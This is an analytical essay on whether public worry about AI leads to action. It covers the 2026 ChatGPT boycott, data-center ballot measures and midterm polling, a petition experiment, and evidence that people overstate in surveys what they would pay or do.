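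None of these figures shows whether the people who quit in March came back. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026) found people in online discussions who had cancelled but thought they might return, and others who had become wary of all chatbots. A few comments can't show which reaction was more common.

ChatGPT's falling market share is no better evidence of a lasting boycott. Hale (2026) reported in June that its share had dropped below 50% for the first time, but also that it had more than a billion monthly users. Alberto points out that ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Over the same period, Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. Grok was the one large rival that QuitGPT told people to avoid, so ethical objections to OpenAI can't have driven much of that shift.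 Tom Grant of the app analytics firm Apptopia told Fortune (2026), three weeks before the Pentagon deal, that users were "naturally diversifying their toolkit" as good alternatives appeared.

Competition and business customers' spending are far more plausible causes of OpenAI's reportedly flat revenue in late 2026 than the boycott. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Even if the report is right, annualized revenue levelled off only after more than doubling from a little over $20 billion in late 2025, and that growth came in the months around and after the boycott. The boycott was also too small to explain the flat revenue, since $48 million is about 0.1% of $50 billion.

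### Switching without abstaining

Most people who acted seem to have switched chatbots rather than given them up. The organizers told Psst.org that theirs was "not an anti-AI movement", and online guides explained how to move from ChatGPT to Claude. YipitData's panel provides a rough check. It included 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. By the end of June, 27.5% of them had stopped paying for ChatGPT, and nine in ten of those were still paying for Claude. Two-thirds of the 2,439 were still paying for both. Because everyone in this group had already chosen to pay for Claude, they were more likely than most people to stay with it, and YipitData doesn't know why some of them left ChatGPT.

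Switching was easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found in a user survey that satisfaction was similar across the leading chatbots, and that ChatGPT's users valued its interface and its fit with their work more than any superiority in its answers. Alberto reports that one in five users already had more than one chatbot app, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. Claude also had a new feature for importing memories, which made starting again somewhat easier for new users. But TechRadar warned that leaving would be a real inconvenience for people who relied heavily on ChatGPT, and that is probably one reason so few subscribers left.

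The Berlin students who bought DVDs behaved similarly. Most of those who minded revealing their income avoided the shop that asked for it only when prices were equal. The chatbot market in March 2026 was close to the equal-price case. Two sellers also differed in an obvious way, which is unusual for AI products. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI had signed a contract. The difference may have been smaller than it looked, since Altman said that OpenAI had secured the same limits and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still willing to work with the military. But customers could understand it from a headline, and they can't judge the quality of a company's safety tests that way.

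The boycott fits the view that people act when a choice is specific and easy, but it offers little evidence that fear of AI will drive customers away from developers. The boycotters' grievances were about Trump, ICE, surveillance and weapons. A person can care about all of those without having an opinion on whether advanced AI might escape human control, and someone terrified of that prospect had no particular reason to prefer one frontier developer to another.

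The organizers' role also fits the third view, in which a committed few matter more than average opinion. They supplied the target, the instructions and a list of rivals before the Pentagon deal made the news, so angry users had alternatives to switch to that weekend. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the news itself. People would have heard about the deal without QuitGPT, and Altman, who later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" according to Futurism, faced many other critics.

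A boycott over catastrophic risk would require more of users. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called for one in September. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) targets generative AI as a whole, because he thinks the companies are building something dangerous that they have no plan to control. Marcus doesn't expect human extinction, but he fears engineered pathogens, wars and attacks on infrastructure. His supporters would have to stop using generative AI altogether, not just switch from ChatGPT to Claude, which brings back the free-rider problem.

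ChatGPT's growth in the two months to early November shows no sign that many people did. But this is only a weak test of what a well-run boycott over safety could achieve, because it involved a single essay rather than an organized campaign. Such a campaign might do better to ask people to switch to whichever developer accepted a clear, checkable safety commitment, rather than to abstain. The industry as a whole would then keep just as many customers.

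### Business customers

Consumers are probably not AI developers' most important customers. Alberto counts about 35 million individual subscribers to ChatGPT. At $20 a month they would bring in $8.4 billion a year, well under half of OpenAI's revenue in late 2025. Much of the rest comes from companies and other organizations, where an employee worried about AI usually can't cancel the contract, because someone in purchasing makes that decision and has to justify it to a boss.

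Business customers switch AI products on a larger scale than consumers do. According to Alberto, Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on large language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Most of that shift must have come before the Pentagon deal. Anthropic's lead is wider in coding, at 54% to 21%, which suggests that businesses were choosing the product that worked better for them. Price, another reason unrelated to public worry, also matters. The Information reported that Google had begun including Gemini in its office software by default and that Microsoft gave business users some Copilot features for free, either of which could lead a company to drop a separate subscription to ChatGPT or Claude.

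Concerned employees and students could still influence these customers. QuitGPT's organizers say one person at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. Cancellation would cost OpenAI as much as losing more than 4,000 individual subscribers. That makes an institution an attractive target for a small group, although the organizers did not report that the university had canceled.

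Large customers can also push developers in the opposite direction. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million because it insisted on limits that many of its new users admired. To replace the full $200 million, it would need about 830,000 people to pay $20 a month for a year.

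## Does concern change how people vote?

Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026, about five weeks after an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of them thought AI was developing too fast. Voters choosing candidates also had high prices, corruption, a war in Iran and an unpopular president to consider, and AI's effect on those results is hard to find. Voters in ten states also decided local measures about data centers, and they voted against the data centers in nearly all of them, usually by about three to one.

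### Where AI ranked

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, asked voters after the election what had driven their choice. AI came last, at 1%, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. But when Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many respondents seem to have wanted a crackdown on AI even though it hadn't driven their vote.

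Gallup (2026) got an even lower figure in July, when it asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. Respondents could name more than one problem, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI. The most common answer was the government and poor leadership, at 28%. Some people who fear losing a job to AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but only 1% named unemployment or jobs.

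More voters called AI important when pollsters asked about it by name. When Gallup asked registered voters in October how important various issues were to their vote, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 30% rated data center construction extremely important, compared with 47% for Iran. It also reports an AP-NORC poll from the same month in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy.

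Polls of people who had just voted seem to conflict on how much data centers mattered. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. NBC's exit poll found much the same, according to pollster Alex Lundry's newsletter (*Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) contrasts the exit polls with NBC's finding before the election that only 3% considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country.

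| Format | Poll | AI or data centers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | Gallup, July | Under 0.5% named technology | 28% named government or poor leadership |
| One choice | Cygnal, after the election (Mills) | 1% | Last on the list |
| One choice | NBC, October (Reason) | 3% | Cost of living came first |
| Several issues allowed | AP-NORC, October (EconoTimes) | 35% | 85% for the economy |
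| Rating | Gallup, October (EconoTimes) | 30% "extremely important" | 47% for Iran |
| Rating | AP Voter Poll (Lundry) | About 25% "crucial" | Corruption and cost of living well ahead |
| Rating | NBC exit poll (Lundry) | 56% crucial or major factor | 90% for government corruption |

The question formats explain most of the spread. An open question shows what people are already thinking about, and a single-choice question shows which issue they put first. A rating question covers each issue separately, so a voter can call all of them major factors. In NBC's exit poll, cost of living (89%), the Iran war (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) also scored well above data centers.

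A hypothetical voter, Elena, cares most about her rent, then the war, then a data center planned near her home. She tells Gallup that prices are the country's biggest problem. In October she picks the cost of living from NBC's list, and on election day she tells NBC that data centers were a major factor in her vote. All three answers are honest, but only the last shows her concern about data centers.

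People also tend to exaggerate when they rate how much an issue affected their vote. In late October, the polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters and split them at random. It asked one half how much a candidate's stance on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether the candidates' stances had affected their choice at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an obvious interest in the subject, but any slant in the sample should have affected both halves alike. The 24-point gap comes from the wording. As Lundry points out, many people will say an issue had some influence unless they are first given the chance to say it had none.

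A lawmaker feels pressure from people who would have voted differently if the lawmaker had taken another position on AI. None of these polls measures that group directly. The 56% includes lifelong Democrats who dislike data centers and would have voted for the Democrat anyway. Single-choice questions come closer because they make people put one issue first, as voting does. But they can miss people too, since a voter who sees no difference between the candidates on their top two issues may decide based on the third. The share of votes that AI changed is probably much nearer to the 1% or 3% than to the 56%, and TrueDot's 33% looks like a generous upper bound.

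Reason objects that the 3% is misleading in another way. Voters' main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, so some of those who named the cost of living were partly complaining about data centers. That seems right, but it points to a backlash against power bills rather than AI.

Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much to voters. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% named inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% named AI or data centers. An office that held this view in April had little reason to fear voters on AI, but the survey predates much of the backlash.

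### Candidates who campaigned against data centers

Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator from Ohio, made data centers central to his campaign against Jon Husted, the Republican who held the seat. His ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and Brown won by about five points. According to Lundry, an August memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck.

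Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) quotes an ad in which Brown accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires for a data center in northwest Ohio. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed to pass. This exchange was about who pays for data centers and did not address whether AI itself is dangerous.

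Brown's margin alone can't show whether data centers decided the race. A voter who switches parties takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if 3% of voters had switched to Brown over data centers, the margin would have moved by six points, just enough to account for his lead. But the 3% is a national figure, and the calculation assumes that all of those voters would otherwise have chosen Husted. That can't be true, because Democrats oppose data centers more than Republicans do. The issue could have been worth a point or two to Brown, or more if Ohioans cared about it more than other Americans did.

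Other Democrats won with similar messages. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took a hard line on data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darlene Graham after running ads that called Graham "Data Center Darline".

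All of these candidates were Democrats running in a very good year for Democrats, so many of them might have won without mentioning data centers. A few weeks earlier, Pew's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) had reported Donald Trump's approval at 30% and an eight-point Democratic lead among registered voters. It also reported that 44% of voters regarded their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump.

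Newsweek tried to isolate the issue by scoring every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated, 13 were boosters. We can't learn anything from that without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 out of 5 for supporting data centers, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so if many Republicans lost for any reason, the losers would mostly have been supporters of data centers. The Senate evidence is weaker because only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores, and Newsweek reached its figure of 60% by adding Graham, who had taken a lot of AI money.

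But Reason cites a comparison in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to offer. Campaigns in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try the message. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, by Newsweek's count, and presumably didn't spread the money evenly between safe and difficult seats. Neither comparison shows how the ads affected the vote.

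The exit polls offer better evidence because they record each voter's opinion and vote together. CBS News found that 62% of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community, compared with 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but Republican opponents still voted mainly for Republicans. A Republican in Ohio could sincerely dislike data centers, see Brown's ads and still vote for Husted because she cared more about her party's positions on abortion or taxes.

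Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8% like them. Even among Republican voters, 44% dislike such officials and 14% like them. These stated attitudes look more threatening than the evidence above, but a voter can dislike one thing about a candidate and still prefer her to the alternative.

An advocacy group says its exit poll shows a larger effect. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Hart Research, polling for the group Climate Power, found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. But voters can prefer one party's position on an issue without basing their vote on it, and Climate Power had a reason to want a big number. The advantage also may not extend to AI more broadly. When Pew Research Center asked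 in July which party people agreed with on AI policy, 51% said neither.

### The money on each side

Two networks of political groups tried to influence how Congress will treat AI. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules for developers, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. Its backers include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and it supported candidates from both parties. Public First, which supports stronger safety rules, received $20 million from Anthropic.

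Alex Bores's run for an open House seat in Manhattan was the race that people in AI policy watched most closely. Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first target, and groups that favor regulation spent money to help him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, and his defeat is hard to interpret.

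The result is weak evidence that voters don't reward a politician for regulating AI, or that AI money can defeat one who does. Bores faced several strong rivals for a seat that rarely comes open. Much of the advertising against him concerned his former employer, the data company Palantir, and its work for immigration authorities, so Democrats who turned against him over that were not rejecting the RAISE Act. Voters who wanted AI regulated could also expect a different Democrat to support it, so they didn't need Bores. And the attacks brought him publicity that few state legislators get, which may have made up for some of the votes he lost because of them.

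The subject of those ads is more informative than the result. If Leading the Future had thought the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, would embarrass Bores in front of Manhattan Democrats, it could have built its campaign around the law. It ran ads about immigration enforcement instead, which suggests that its strategists expected the law to be harmless to him, or even popular. But a popular law doesn't win a candidate a primary unless voters give the issue priority.

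Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups in favor of faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories in the general election. Graham, a Republican, lost after receiving $4.5 million from the industry. Because it was a terrible year for Republicans, her defeat shows that the money wasn't enough to win her the race, but it doesn't show that the money hurt her.

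Win rates are a poor way to judge either network. A group that supports 50 candidates, 45 of whom hold safe seats, can report a 90% success rate without having changed any results. A group that spends its money on close races may lose half of them and still have far more influence. To learn whether voters punish or reward positions on AI, researchers would need to compare similar races that differed mainly in those positions, but in 2026 the positions were closely tied to party almost everywhere.

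### The votes on data centers

The local measures avoided that problem because they carried no party labels on the ballot. Ballotpedia counted 41 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects.

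Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), Lundry's tracker, lists 47 measures, of which opponents of data centers won 46. It counts a no to "should the council approve data centers?" as a vote to restrict them. In 13 of the measures, a yes vote meant allowing a data center. The wording matters because some people vote no on anything they find confusing. But data centers lost both when yes meant building and when yes meant a ban, so confusion can't explain the pattern.

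The margins were large. The median measure had 77% on the restricting side, and of about 260,000 votes on all 47, 73% were for restriction. Lundry also sorts the results by type:

| What the measure did | Number | Average vote to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for advice on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Decided on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Banned data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
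| Paused construction | 7 | 74% |
| Banned data centers above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Set a process rule that didn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Required a bond before a tax break (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

Ohio had 21 of the measures. In Wilmington, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings with a majority of about 80%. In Ashville, a similar majority overturned the village's agreement for two data centers and a gas plant.

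Larger places voted the same way. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 ballots favored restrictions. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 outside Los Angeles, 83% had voted to keep a ban when Lundry wrote, with some ballots still uncounted. In Harwood, where the industry won, roughly 320 of the 430 voters (about 75%) sided with it.

These results closely match earlier polls. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one. Excluding people with no opinion, as an election does, 77% were opposed, the same as the median result in November. A CNBC poll in October found 63% against a nearby AI data center and 13% for one, which is 83% opposed among people who took a side, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). In May, Gallup found that seven in ten people were opposed and 48%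 were strongly opposed, as Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*.

The match is less exact than it looks, because those polls were national and the votes took place in a few dozen communities. For a closer comparison, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. November's measures to ban data centers above a size or power limit, several of which were in Ohio towns, also averaged 71% support.

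However, the towns that voted were not a random sample. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Residents of a town that welcomes a data center don't collect signatures against it, so the results probably overstate opposition in the average town. Even so, support didn't shrink between the polls and the vote, whereas support for California's Proposition 24 fell more than 20 points between a campaign's last poll and the vote.

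### AI, or the electric bill?

Most of these voters seem to have been worried about local effects. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said harms from AI, 15% said strain on the power grid, and 13% said water use. If those figures held in the towns that voted, worry about AI mattered but didn't decide the results. Subtracting 15 points from the median vote of 77% leaves 62%, which is still enough to pass the restriction.

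Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of that issue that people could see and vote against. In a University of Houston poll he cites, 76% of Texas voters thought a nearby data center would raise their power bills. Mahoney quotes Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter and found that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time. Pollution worried people too, especially in Black communities that had already fought industrial sites.

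The timing also suggests that general worry about AI wasn't the main cause. Pew's measure of that worry has hardly moved since 2023, yet data centers were practically a non-issue as recently as 2025, according to Reason. One possible cause is growing concern about AI's effects on the environment. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who are very or extremely concerned about these effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year. Another possible cause is construction itself, which gave far more people a proposed site to object to.

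People can also oppose data centers without wanting AI to slow down. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement in the CNBC poll, nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of home, so at least 13% opposed one without favoring a pause.

AI is still relevant, though. At a Newsweek event described by Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that broader anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centers. Buchanan's focus groups give this some support. Participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When told that data centers also run GPS and Netflix, some answered that those already worked fine. People would probably have objected less to a warehouse that used as much power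 but stored vaccines.

Some voters were also angry at officials. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves. Wilmington fits this explanation best. The developer had reportedly left, so residents had no urgent need to stop a data center, but they could still overrule the council that had invited one.

### Why the local question worked

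Republicans opposed data centers in their communities by almost two to one, yet most voted for Republican candidates. Persily said Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning places voted much alike on the local measures. Opposition to data centers had a decisive effect on those measures but little visible effect on the candidate races.

The local measure matched the attitude closely, so by the compatibility principle the attitude should be a good predictor of the vote. A Wilmington voter with an opinion about data centers on that land could vote on that specific issue without giving up her party or her views on immigration. But if she voted for Brown because of data centers, she would also be voting for his positions on everything else, and he would be only one of a hundred senators.

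Ballot measures also gave voters a choice between two sides, which races for office did not always do. In several races, both candidates had become critical of data centers, so a voter who cared deeply about the issue could have no one to vote against. Ballot measures were often decided by few enough people that one vote could feel useful. Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning, its only way to gain a say over a planned data center, with 53% of 627 votes, a margin of fewer than 50.

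Voters also give up very little personally when they restrict a data center. Their town may lose tax revenue and construction jobs, but they can still use a chatbot, which can run on servers in another state. The results show that people will act on a concern when acting is decisive and requires little sacrifice, but they are much weaker evidence of how much people would give up.

In Lundry's table, support for restrictions seems to depend on a measure's wording and subject. It was highest when voters were asked directly whether they wanted data centers, and lowest for rules about procedure. Measures that used the words "data center" averaged 76% for the restricting side, and the nine that didn't averaged 64%. The towns also have different histories, so wording may not explain the whole gap. The advisory votes at the top of the table had no legal force, which makes them closer to an opinion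 poll than to a decision. But support was almost as high in binding votes on specific projects, so people don't seem to have held back when the result counted.

Distance has a similar effect in surveys. In a Stockton University survey, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

Advocates of AI safety have no obvious local target like the field outside Wilmington. A town can refuse a building, but it can't require a developer in San Francisco to test a model, and none of the 41 measures included such a requirement. The closest in form may be Harwood's, the one that failed. It would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects were approved, much as safety advocates want independent evaluation before powerful models are released. About 25% of Harwood voters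 supported the rule, while 86% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. We can't predict how a safety initiative would do from one small-town vote on a different subject, but the result is a reason not to expect 86% support.

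## Will people act and pay for AI regulation?

Someone who votes against a data center gives up little and is usually at the polls anyway. Demanding national rules for AI takes more initiative because there is rarely a ballot measure. The rules may also cost people money or delay products they like. The closest direct test of whether people will make the effort is a petition experiment in three countries.

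### From promise to signature

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A survey company paid them for about 15 minutes of their time. They answered questions about AI and automation and could choose one of three petitions on the public petition website Change.org, or none. One petition asked politicians to protect workers from automation and AI, another asked them to promote the technology, and a third, "balanced" petition asked for both. On the last screen, anyone who had chosen a petition got a link to sign it.

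In a control group of 3,304 people who had read none of the political messages the researchers were testing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43% (about 4,900 people) said they would sign, but only 320 did. That is just under 3% of the sample and roughly 7% of those who said they would.

Even if only 3% of people sign a petition, that is a lot of signatures in a large country. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same behavior across whole populations would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. Alastair Mactaggart's campaign won California's privacy law with signatures from about 1.6% of residents, so AI campaigners who could get 3% to sign would have far more signatures than they needed.

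But the calculation assumes that every adult would be asked to sign under the same conditions as the people in the experiment. They were already at a screen, had just spent 15 minutes thinking about AI, and had picked a petition minutes earlier. A real campaign has to find its signers, which is expensive. The signatures were also split among three petitions: 52% were for the balanced one, 36% for the one to protect workers, and 12% for the one to promote AI. If Americans divided in the same way, the 6.8 million would include about 2.4 million people asking for workers to be protected and 800,000 asking for AI to be promoted.

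People who chose the protective petition weren't the most likely to sign it. If the whole sample chose petitions in roughly the same proportions as the control group, about 9% of those who chose the balanced petition signed it, compared with 6% for the protective petition and 3% for the pro-AI one. This counts against the view that alarm drives action. One possible reason is that signing is public, and a moderate petition is safer to sign. In a follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition more than the others with happiness and political correctness, and less with anger and fear.

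The 7% figure is hard to apply to other campaigns. The researchers wanted to put the link right beside the question about signing, but the survey company didn't allow it, so people first had to answer more questions on topics such as their jobs and their trust in institutions. By the time they saw the link, the paid part of the survey was over. They also had to leave an anonymous survey for a public website, though the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would feel exposed. Some people who didn't sign probably just wanted to be finished. A campaign that let people sign with one tap should do better than 7%, and one that emailed them a week later would probably do worse.

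The experiment also took place before the ChatGPT boycott and the backlash against data centers. All three petitions were about jobs and the economy, and none mentioned catastrophe or safety testing. People who fear losing control of AI might be either more or less willing to sign a petition about that, but we can't tell which from these results.

Two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again. A quarter said they had looked up a political leader's position on AI or automation. Half said they had become politically active on the issue or would in the future, mostly by discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. Such conversations may spread concern, but legislators don't hear them. And since so few people had kept a promise to sign a petition, many of those who only said they would become active later probably won't.

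### What the political messages changed

Everyone outside the control group read one of three short speeches by an invented politician before answering the questions about policy and petitions. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic speech, he predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and riches for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, he called the future uncertain and promised some promotion of AI and some protection for workers. Respondents had to answer questions about the speech correctly to continue.

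The table shows how each speech changed people's answers compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic speech, the one most like a campaign about AI risk, made more people want government action but didn't make more people willing to sign for it. The estimated effect on signing is imprecise, ranging from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three. Still, the result looks like a small version of the attitude-behavior gap. Differences between worried and unworried people can't explain it, because the researchers assigned the speeches at random.

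The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is much broader than this result. The balanced and optimistic speeches reduced willingness to sign a petition, but the alarming one did not. The balanced speech mostly reduced willingness to sign the pro-AI petition, by 3.4 points, and had no significant effect on the protective one. The optimistic speech reduced support for the protective petition by 2.3 points. When Battiston and colleagues split the results by country, the fall in willingness was statistically clear only in the United States, where each of those two speeches cut it by about five points.

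The researchers also measured all of these effects by asking people what they would do. They couldn't link Change.org signatures to the speeches, so they don't know whether any speech changed how many people signed. Reading one speech by a politician with no party is also not much like living through a campaign in which parties take sides and buy advertisements. In the follow-up survey, the researchers found no lasting effect of the speeches on policy preferences.

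The pessimistic speech did make some groups more willing to sign the worker-protection petition. Willingness rose by almost eight points among people over 65, by about five among people not in work, education or training, and by about three among people whose jobs are more exposed to AI. The researchers looked at a dozen groups, so a few should show differences by chance, but the increases of eight and five points are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. Many people in those two groups were probably retired, so they may have been worried about other people's jobs.

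Optimism had a similar effect in an experiment with 2,142 Americans, where positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). Developers who advertise the benefits of AI may therefore weaken demand for rules without arguing against any particular rule.

### How much people exaggerate when they promise money

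Signing a petition is free, but people who support AI regulation might also have to accept higher prices or worse products. Many studies have examined how well people predict what they will pay.

"Hypothetical bias" is economists' term for people's tendency to promise more in a survey than they give when the choice is real. To measure it, researchers ask people how much they would pay for something, then have them or a similar group pay with real money. If people say $20 on average but pay $10, the ratio of stated to actual payment is 2. The ratio depends a good deal on what is for sale. In early experiments, people consistently overstated what they would pay for hunting permits but were about right on pints of strawberries.

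List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, thought some of this gap came from studies that asked for real and hypothetical payments in different ways. They kept only studies that used the same method for both, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 2.60, but a few very large overstatements, one of them 25-fold, pulled it up. The median was 1.35, so in the typical comparison, people who said they would pay $13.50 would have paid $10.

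Later reviews also give different estimates of the bias. Kanya (2019) reports that promised payments averaged 3.2 times real ones, although its pooled estimates were only 1.79 and 2.37, depending on the measure. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* found an average bias of only 21%, with more exaggeration for more expensive products. Murphy and colleagues found a similar pattern, with hardly any bias for promises of about $10 but a factor of two for promises of $32.50.

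Suppose ChatGPT subscribers told a pollster they would pay $5 a month more for a model that independent experts had tested. Dividing by these average exaggeration factors suggests they would actually pay about $1.60 to $4. The lower end may be more realistic because safer AI is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay. List and Gallet found more exaggeration for public goods, and Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence for the same pattern.

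By comparison, about 15 people in the petition experiment promised to sign for every one who did. This ratio counts people, while the other compares amounts of money. But 15 is so far above the usual ratio for money that inconvenience may have kept many people from signing, with ordinary exaggeration accounting for the rest of the gap.

These experiments mostly test what people will pay on their own. A law makes everyone pay, and voters in Washington State voted twice on whether to accept that kind of shared cost to address climate change.

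### When a carbon tax reached the ballot

Washington was the first US state to hold a popular vote on a carbon tax, and it was a friendly place to try. In 2016 it gave Hillary Clinton her tenth-highest share of the vote, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy (2019). Two different campaigns put a tax on the ballot. Yoram Bauman, an economist who also performs stand-up comedy, led the first and tried to win over moderates by giving the money back through other tax cuts. A coalition of progressive groups designed the second, which would have spent nearly all the money on the environment. The details and results in the table come from Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*

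| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per ton of carbon dioxide | $15, then $25 after six months | $15 |
| Yearly increase | 3.5%, up to $100 a ton | $2 until the state met its climate goals |
| Use of the money | Lower sales tax, rebates for low-income workers, lower tax on manufacturers | 70% clean air and energy, 25% water and forests, 5% communities |
| Voted yes | 40.75% | 43.44% |

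Polls had suggested much more support. In national surveys that Anderson and colleagues cite, 50% of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels in 2016, and 68% supported making fossil fuel companies pay a carbon tax in 2018. The wording of the second question probably raised support by naming the companies as the payers.

A poll about the actual measure came closer to the result. Secaira (2018), in *Elway Poll*, reported that four weeks before the 2018 vote, 50% of 400 registered voters in Washington supported Initiative 1631, 36% opposed it and 14% were undecided. Yet 57% voted no. Opponents and undecided voters together made up only 50% of the poll, so some supporters must have changed their minds or stayed home, unless the sample was unrepresentative (the margin of error was five points). An AI campaign with 50% support and many undecided voters a month before an election should probably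 expect to lose.

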